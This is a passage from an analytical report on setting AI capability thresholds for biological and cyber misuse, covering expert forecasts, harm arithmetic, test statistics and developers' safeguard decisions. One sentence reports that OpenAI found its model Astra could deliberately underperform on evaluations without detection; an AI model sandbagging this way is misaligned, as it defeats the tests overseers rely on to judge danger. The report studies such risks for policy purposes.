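Superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row include keeping models' weights private, protecting models against jailbreaks, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check customers and orders. Experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk. The measures depend on governments as well as AI companies, because no AI company can make a DNA supplier check its customers.

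The experts expected the capabilities themselves to arrive much later than they did. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched the team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

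Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times higher.

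### Testing the forecasters

The later survey also asked forecasters to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts were the second most accurate of the three groups, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but with only 17 of them and one trial, the result could be partly chance. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions about which kind of expertise is more useful.

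In the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult virology questions and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. No general rule that experts are too alarmed, or too relaxed, fits both results.

Most forecasters changed their estimate of outbreak risk only slightly once they knew the trial result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The spread narrowed considerably, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group.

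The forecasters did think the trial was relevant. If half of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 1.3%. The success rate would then be ten times as high, but the estimated risk only about four times as high. This suggests that forecasters expect other obstacles to stop many of the people who acquire the skills.

### Numbers that don't match

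Disagreement tends to grow as the event becomes more extreme. In an earlier forecasting tournament, described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert put the risk of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.8%. For human extinction from the same cause, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so a few unusual views could have moved their median.

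Righetti asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters to review his estimates and give their own. In several cases, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap, even though each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Uncertainty also grew with each assumption about the real world. The typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

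The reviewers' median estimates were mostly close to Righetti's own. They had read his reasoning and estimates before giving theirs, so their agreement supports his estimates less than independent agreement would. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing reviewers and anchoring them.

A survey's definition of catastrophe can matter as much as its choice of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards. An annual risk of 0.3%, by comparison, is about 1.5% over five years. But the Delphi study counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, and a wave of cyberattacks could cause such losses without killing anyone. The two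 estimates may therefore be compatible, and comparing them directly would be misleading.

### Nine experts on ransomware

The nearest cyber equivalent is much smaller. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine used IDEA to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small companies. For each of several benchmark tasks, they assumed that attackers had a model able to solve it, and estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance of each step of an attack succeeding.

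The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder. They were therefore least certain about the most capable models, which companies most need to judge.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as people who take their colleagues' views seriously might. They calculated a correlation for each expert, which would be 1 if the expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts gave narrow ranges even though their estimates were far from everyone else's. They may have been right, but they can't all have been as well informed as their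 narrow ranges implied.

Because the process takes weeks or months, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Those differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but one model played all of them, so their agreement is poor evidence that they were right.

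### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are about facts. Righetti's sources disagree on how hard it is for science graduates to learn the laboratory skills, and on whether viruses described in published research would spread if someone released them. Experiments can settle some of these disagreements, as Active Site's trial partly did. Other facts are secret or deliberately hard to find, and people who write public reviews of virus research try not to reveal which results are the most worrying. Righetti proposes that the US national security community appoint panels to judge the most sensitive work. The panels could use information that outside experts lack, but outsiders would struggle to check their reasoning.

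Experts may also be picturing different attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues that nobody can say whether AI increases biological risk without a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. A researcher picturing a lone beginner and one picturing a state laboratory could give very different answers without contradicting each other. The ransomware researchers favoured kinds of attack that were common in the past, which gave them better data but makes an unprecedented attack easier to miss.

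People who agree on the risk estimates can still disagree about what to do. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, mostly because of a small chance of a very large epidemic. He concludes that this calls for targeted safeguards but not overreaction. Someone more averse to catastrophe could accept the same estimates and still want the developer to withhold the model. A virologist's opinion deserves no special weight in that disagreement, because knowledge of biology can't resolve it.

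Conflicts of interest can also affect the results, even when the experts are honest. AI companies choose and pay many of the people who judge their models, while biosecurity researchers find it easier to raise money when others take the threat seriously. Jiang and colleagues warn that experts who are eager to take part in an elicitation may hold stronger opinions than those who are not. They recommend recording why people decline. It would have been useful to know why 34 cybersecurity experts did not join the ransomware study.

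### Would a fixed rule be better?

The case against relying on experts is fairly strong. They are overconfident, their credentials are a weak guide to their accuracy, and on catastrophic risks they rarely find out whether they were right. Even after a forecast's deadline passes, it may be unclear whether the forecast was right. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack.

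Numerical thresholds can still depend on judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. It also reproduces a threshold from Magic, an AI coding company, for a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Magic chose the factor of ten, and anyone applying the threshold would have to estimate what the attack costs now and what it would cost with the model.

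More elaborate calculations also depend on expert judgement. Anterola and colleagues propose common cyber thresholds based on expected harm, but they describe their attack volumes, success rates and other inputs as "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own informed guesses. They want to replace many of these with expert estimates from an IDEA process, so experts would still supply many of the inputs.

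Fixing a rule in advance prevents a company from moving the threshold after it sees an awkward score, but it also preserves the designers' mistakes. If a regulator had based a rule on the 2025 survey and treated any model that matched the top virology team as raising the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, OpenAI's o3 would have triggered it that April. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters months later, the median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3%.

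The two surveys had different participants, which may explain some of this. Experts may also have expected a model that good at virology questions to be good at much else, and become less worried when o3 wasn't. Or they may have failed to follow their own earlier reasoning. The rule would have been a false alarm if o3's narrower abilities justified their change of mind, and a useful correction if they were being inconsistent. It would take more expert judgement to decide which.

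## Turning capability into an estimate of harm

To base a capability threshold on harm, a company has to combine test results with expert estimates of what attackers would do. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide first how much risk is tolerable, then work out what capability would exceed it. They cite US nuclear regulation as a precedent, where officials use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate. They argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk it later finds. It also leaves the company free to change its safeguards as better ones appear.

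But a limit on estimated risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, and estimates of AI risk are already unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

### The arithmetic

For each route to harm, such as phishing or ransomware, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and by the average harm from a success (H). The analyst does this for a world with the AI model and for a world without it, takes the difference, and adds up the differences for all the routes:

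added harm = Σ [(N × P × H with AI) − (N × P × H without AI)]

An attack usually has several stages, and the attacker must get through all of them. The chance of success is the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. With six stages, lowering the chance of passing each one from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the overall chance of success from 0.53 to 0.12.

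One difficult stage can keep the overall chance of success low even when the other stages are easy. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of passing each of five stages and a 0.1 chance of passing the sixth, so about 6% of attempts succeed. A model that raises all five easy stages to 0.95 increases the overall success rate to about 8%, while one that raises only the hard stage, to 0.5, increases it to about 30%.

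Some stages offer a choice of methods, which makes them easier to pass. If phishing gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and exploiting an unpatched flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 44% of the time, assuming the two succeed independently.

In an invented example with a single route, criminals without AI make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, for a total of $200 million. With AI, they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of $450 million. AI therefore adds $250 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $100 million, and the higher success rate on its own would also have added $100 million. The remaining $50 million comes from the extra attempts also succeeding at the higher rate.

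Suppose the company's limit is $500 million of added harm, and an expert puts the success rate with AI at 5% instead of 3%. The total becomes $750 million, of which the model adds $550 million, so one expert's estimate is enough to put the model over the limit. The model exceeds the limit at success rates above about 4.7%, and tests on a cyber range can't show whether real criminals would succeed 4% or 5% of the time.

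The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public service. For other release conditions, they calculate the factor by multiplying attackers' access to the model, how much of its capability they retain, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. They then add an allowance for leakage, so strict vetting of customers can't remove all the exposure. The table applies their factors to the invented example.

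| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $500 million |
| Public service | 1 | $250 million |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $113 million to $150 million |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.25 million to $23 million |
| Internal only | About 0 | About 0 |

The range for vetted users is wide because a low-skilled criminal would rarely pass an identity check, while an intelligence service could pose as a legitimate customer. If the expert who said 5% is right, safety filters would cut the added harm from $550 million to between $250 million and $330 million, and the company could release the model only with filters. However, Anterola and colleagues chose all of these factors themselves, without measurements of how well any safeguard works.

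### An estimate for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues used this method to estimate the harm from a public release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For the harm without AI, they used an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divided it among ten routes, from stolen passwords to attacks on a national scale, and estimated how many extra attempts AI would produce on each route and how often those would succeed. The estimated added harm was $67.9 billion a year.

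Two of the inputs are based on measurements. The $500 billion comes from surveys of British businesses and American individuals and from figures on security spending, though its 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from AISI's 32-step range, where the more recent result was 6 completions in 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues guessed the rest, including the division among routes, the number of extra attempts and the success rates on other routes.

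The range result has little effect on the estimated harm. Almost $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small companies, so a model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion. Most of the estimate therefore depends on an assumption that AI leads to 10–20% more attempts at mass-market crime, which makes the estimate a poor way to tell a dangerous model from a much weaker one.

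The calculation also leaves out the part of the formula that covers attempts that would happen without AI but succeed more often with it. For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed and do $4 million of harm each. They assume AI adds 5,000 attempts that succeed 60% of the time, which adds $12 billion of harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. In the invented example, counting only the extra attempts would lower the estimate of added harm from $250 million to $150 million.

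Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate a second way, by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, using figures from Murray and colleagues' study of ransomware against small companies. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% figure. They acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. The estimates may differ partly because AISI's range gives the model access to the network and has no active defenders, while the 8.4% includes the chances of breaking in and doing the damage.

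### A common floor for cyber, but not for biology

The cyber floor that Anterola and colleagues propose for all companies avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could sometimes complete the 32-step range using at most 100 million tokens. Testers would fix the set-up and the number of attempts in advance. No model had completed the range before 2026, so Anterola and colleagues treat the first completion as a real change in capability that is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. Higher floors would cover finding flaws autonomously and breaking into hardened targets without help.

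Under this rule, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, would both have triggered stronger safeguards in April 2026. OpenAI did classify GPT-5.5 as High and add safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold and restricted access to Mythos Preview voluntarily.

A single lucky attempt can satisfy the rule. Anterola and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, but with the method they chose, one completion is always enough. The rule can also miss a model that sometimes succeeds, since a model that completes the range 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts.

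For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set a floor. Real attacks are so rare that experts would have to guess all three terms of the formula. Biology also has no equivalent of the 32-step range. Some tests leave room for higher scores, some have support from several organisations, and Anthropic's expert trials cover much of the path to a weapon, but no test has all three properties.

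They do describe what a future floor would need. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of passing each stage, and the floor would apply if AI substantially raised the overall chance of success, perhaps doubling it. The improvement would have to come at the stages that currently stop attackers. Models already do well on the informational stages, so further gains there might change little.

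Righetti converted test results into an estimate of risk, despite limited data, by combining historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Even a very uncertain estimate can help a government decide whether cheap safeguards are worthwhile, since the low end of its range may be enough to justify them. But it can't establish whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

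### From benchmark scores to risk

Murray and colleagues built more detailed cyber models in December 2025, using the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Their nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each scenario has four risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, to break the chance of success into steps.

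Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate how AI would change these factors. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each risk factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task. An analyst can then find the hardest task a new model solves and use the matching estimates. A computer repeatedly draws values for the factors from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible harm.

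The benchmark scores are measured. The estimates of harm without AI draw on crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, though attackers rarely publicise their failures. Every step from a benchmark score to an estimate of additional harm relies on judgement. Human experts made those judgements for only one of the nine scenarios, and a language model simulating experts made them for the rest.

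In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce harm. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that the reduction also had a statistical cause, since the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than those for a world without AI, which lowered the averages.

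Suppose the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million, but it could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million. The formula that Murray and colleagues used for such quantities gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely figure at $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million, which halves the estimated harm.

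Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as their finding that AI helps most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage. They also assume that attackers have full use of the AI despite any safeguards, and that defenders do not improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

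### A network that takes in new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) proposes estimating harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues used a simple network of this kind. The proposed network would add defences and changes in attackers' behaviour, and analysts would update the probabilities as evidence came in.

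Its example is phishing, where the quality of AI writing and the strength of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. The proposal collects evidence that could go into such a network but does not produce a risk estimate. In one experiment it cites, 54% of people clicked on links in AI-generated messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97.25% of phishing messages. At those rates, 1,000 AI-generated messages would get 540 clicks with no filter and about 15 with a filter that good, provided the messages it missed were no more persuasive than the rest.

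When data are scarce, an analyst can treat an expert's opinion as if it were a number of observed cases. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks will succeed, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 cases. If 25 of the next 50 attacks succeed, the combined estimate becomes 44%. With a weight of 200 cases, it would be only 34%. The choice of weight matters most when there are few real cases.

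Click rates, filter performance and the number of past attacks can be measured, but experts would have to estimate many of the links between them. According to the proposal, there is no standard method for turning an evaluation result into a probability. The network may be most immediately useful for deciding what to test next. An analyst can vary each input in turn, see which one changes the estimated risk most, and spend the testing budget on that input.

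### False precision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and the $67.9 billion estimate of added harm looks more exact than it is. Moving the $500 billion starting point to either end of its confidence interval changes the estimate to $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion. That range still leaves out the uncertainty in the guessed inputs.

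Anterola and colleagues reply that one conclusion still holds. The harm from a public release would exceed their reference figure of $1 billion a year, even at the bottom of the range. If AI helped defenders prevent all of the added mass-market crime, about $18 billion would remain. Someone who agrees with Saxe that AI-written scams have not revolutionised crime might doubt that AI produces 10–20% more attempts. But the increase would have to be well under 1% on every route to bring the total below $1 billion.

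The estimate for vetted users is much less robust. It is $0.32 billion at the central starting point and $0.63 billion at the top of the interval, so it would exceed $1 billion if the exposure factors were too low by three or four times. The calculation gives a company a reasonable argument against offering such a model to everyone without strong safeguards, but little assurance that vetting customers is enough.

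Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. In the invented example, everyone can see that the dispute is over whether the success rate is 3% or 5%, and they can look for evidence. Two people who disagree about whether a model provides "significant" uplift may never discover what they disagree about.

### Stages that succeed or fail together

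Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives the right answer only if each rate applies to attackers who have passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of success at each of six stages, while the other half have a 30% chance. The average chance at each stage is 60%, and six stages at that rate give an overall chance of just under 5%. But the skilled attackers succeed 53% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true success rate is about 27%.

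Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking experts to estimate the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one. Anterola and colleagues leave the correlation out of their cyber model. For biology, however, they recommend separate estimates for each type of attacker, which would deal with the problem in this example.

AI may make the error worse. A model that is good at one stage is often good at several others, so an analyst who changes one stage at a time can miss most of the effect. Software can also retry with little effort. An attacker with a 70% chance of passing a stage on one attempt has a 91% chance with two independent attempts. Across six such stages, allowing two attempts at each raises the overall chance of success from 12% to 57%. In a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert a defender and make the second less likely to work.

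### Averages and catastrophes

Companies wrote their thresholds with catastrophes in mind, but common, smaller crimes can dominate an average. In Anterola and colleagues' estimate, strategic attacks on a national scale account for about $2.4 million of the $67.9 billion total. A threshold based on that total would depend mostly on phishing and fraud.

A dangerous change can also stay below a limit on average harm. Suppose attacks that each cause $10 billion in damage happen once a century on average, and AI makes them happen once every 20 years. This adds $400 million a year to expected harm, which is below the $500 million limit in the invented example. But the chance of at least one such attack in the next decade rises from about 10% to 39%.

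Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. Nuclear regulators already limit probabilities directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the UK rule that a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company could set a similar limit on the probability of catastrophic losses, alongside its limit on average harm. It would then need good estimates of how likely very rare events are, which experts find especially hard to give.

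### When models outgrow the test

Murray and colleagues estimate harm from benchmark scores, so once a model can solve every task in the benchmarks, a stronger model gets the same estimate. They based their late-2025 estimates on a model that solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy. They chose AISI's range instead, but within a few months models had gone from never completing it to completing it six times in ten. Researchers can switch to harder tests, but they then have to ask experts again what the new scores imply.

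*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes replacing some of this guesswork with measurements. Researchers would run trials to measure how much various models help people with harmful tasks, then fit a formula that predicts this uplift from the models' benchmark scores. They could apply the formula to each new model and run another human trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level.

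This would be a considerable improvement if there were enough comparable trials to fit the formula, but there are few in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks with those from laboratory work. It also recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user, which would leave even fewer trials for each formula. Since developers most need an estimate for their strongest model yet, the formula would often have to predict the effects of capabilities that no model in the trials had.

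## Deciding when the evidence cannot settle the question

Tests, expert estimates and risk models often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer must still decide what to do with it. The decision then depends on where the developer's policy places the burden of proof. Inconclusive results do not trigger safeguards if the policy requires them only after someone has shown that the model is dangerous, but they do if the policy requires safeguards until someone has shown that the model is below the threshold.

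### How little a run of failures rules out

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still be dangerous. Suppose it tries an attack 20 times and never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 attempts about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result rules out only rates above about 14%. At that rate, an attacker who tries ten times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out rates above 1%, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a success.

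OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a simulated online retailer that no model could break into unaided, with 30 attempts at each version of the test. Thirty failures are consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%. The true rate here was probably much lower, because the models found the retailer's servers but rarely got further. A model that always failed at the last step would also score zero, even though it would be much closer to succeeding.

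Error bars can understate uncertainty. OpenAI calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling a model's own attempts, and it warned that they can be too narrow when the pass rate is near zero and there are few attempts. If a model fails all 20 attempts, every resample also contains 20 failures, so the calculated interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Any finding that a model lacks a capability is also weaker if the model can deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when pushed to.

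### How much doubt is enough

A company can make two kinds of mistake. It can add safeguards that a model didn't need, at a cost F in lost sales and blocked work. Or it can leave a dangerous model unprotected, at a cost M, the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, adding safeguards risks an average loss of (1 − p) × F, and holding off risks an average loss of p × M. The company should therefore treat the threshold as crossed when

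p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, adding safeguards is the better choice whenever the probability that the capability can be exploited in practice is above 10%. For example, if a false alarm costs $100 million and a miss costs $900 million, then at a probability of 20%, holding off costs $180 million on average and adding safeguards costs $80 million. At 5%, holding off costs $45 million on average and adding safeguards costs $95 million.

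Each protective measure has its own F, so a company may reasonably take one step and not another on the same evidence. Halting development would make sense only above 75% if it cost $2.7 billion and prevented the same $900 million of harm. Less effective safeguards also need stronger evidence. If the $100 million safeguards prevented only half the harm, the trigger would rise from 10% to 18%.

The answer also depends on whose losses go into the formula. The company pays for most false alarms, while the public suffers most of the harm from a miss. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability passed 53%.

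OpenAI and Anthropic have explained their decisions without giving probabilities. When a company writes that it "cannot rule out" a capability, it could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. Either might justify a filter that is easy to add, but a 40% chance is a much stronger reason to stop a training run.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required it to apply stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, partly because its planning trial was too small to determine which side of the threshold the model was on.

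Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. It did so partly out of caution and partly because early use would let it test and refine the protections before they became essential. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing them after concluding that its previous model did not require ASL-3, because it expected that later models might.

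The protections included classifiers that screen requests and answers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic aimed the classifiers at extended help with weapons and did not try to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so at that speed a thief would need a long time to copy them, giving the company a better chance of noticing.

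The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One reader replied that they couldn't see how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The protections were the same for users either way, but the distinction mattered to Anthropic because it had reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic was still improving the protections.

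Two months after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

In tests, the agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It had the best score yet at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell below the median expert's 42%. Its advantage was in finding and combining information. SecureBio's testers gave it ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature and that OpenAI's o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

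Seven specialists then spent three to five hours each with a version that rarely refused requests. They found its biological knowledge close to an expert's, but some details were wrong in ways that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They were most concerned about a resourceful novice who kept going despite such errors.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and that several improvements could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it, but it is no particular reason to act on this model instead of on o3 or the next one. If progress is gradual and the threshold vague, the company has to pick a point, and it could have defended a different choice about as easily.

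### A pass that proves little

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. The model was built mainly for programming, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI reached the decision. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required the skill to find advanced exploits, to carry an attack through from beginning to end, and to work consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. It matched each of these three skills to a test and set an early-warning score, called a "canary threshold", for each test.

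GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because none of them involved a well-defended target. It therefore concluded it could not rule out High capability, and added safeguards.

A hypothetical example shows why this makes sense. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 30% chance that a model has High capability. A model with that capability would pass all three tests 95% of the time, and one without it would pass them all half the time. Failing any test would lower the probability of High capability to 4%, while passing all three would raise it only to 45%. That is too low to declare the threshold crossed, but far above a 10% trigger for adding safeguards.

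The result was also close. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent to count as High. On the consistency test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also considered other evidence, and every pass mark creates close cases. Still, the new classification does not imply a sudden jump in capability.

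OpenAI was less careful in its public messaging than in the system card. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", while the company said in its announcement that it did not have definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Headlines about a model that "hits" a threshold can make people think that someone has measured the danger.

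OpenAI responded with safety training, automated monitoring, vetted access to the most advanced cyber functions and action against abusive accounts. It later applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to have them.

Google can also use its alert thresholds to report a result like this. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, so it may have added protections even when it reports that level as "not reached".

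### Mythos 5 and a threshold almost reached

In June 2026, Anthropic had to make two judgements about the biological risk of the model behind Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards.

The judgement about known weapons (CB-1) was fairly easy, because Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for several weaker models and would have needed compelling evidence to treat a stronger one more leniently. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident that the model had crossed the threshold, but treated it as though it had. The automated tests gave only partial support. The model scored 0.91 on one long virology task and 0.77 on another, where 0.80 counted as notable. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers use, it succeeded for two of ten pathogens, and even Anthropic's lower level of concern required all ten.

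The judgement about novel weapons (CB-2) was much harder, because the model would have to stand in for world-leading specialists. The strongest evidence that it could do so came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist and had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

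Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the advantage would have been without it. And with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, even if they and the specialists had been equally good at the task.

Evidence on the other side came from specialists who probed the model for dangerous help and from a trial in which five teams planned a catastrophic attack. The model was good at combining published ideas but rarely produced new ones. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. All of the teams' plans had critical gaps.

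Anthropic also discounted the good results for more general reasons. In its experience, models do worse at real work than at clearly specified test tasks, and getting the best scientific work from them takes considerable expertise in both science and AI. It also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also concluded that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances. Anthropic had replaced the wording of CB-2 weeks earlier, and under the old wording the same findings would have made a strong case that the model had crossed the threshold.

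Anthropic added protections for CB-2 anyway. New classifiers on Fable 5 pass requests about frontier biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos 5 instead. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state determined to get the unprotected model could have a significant chance of succeeding, for example by stealing the weights. It rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

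Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the successor models in September. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards.

### Astra, from doubt to a verdict

OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt to a firm verdict on Astra's cyber capability, and it took many of its internal precautions before reaching that verdict. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, after a few days of testing, it could not rule out Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

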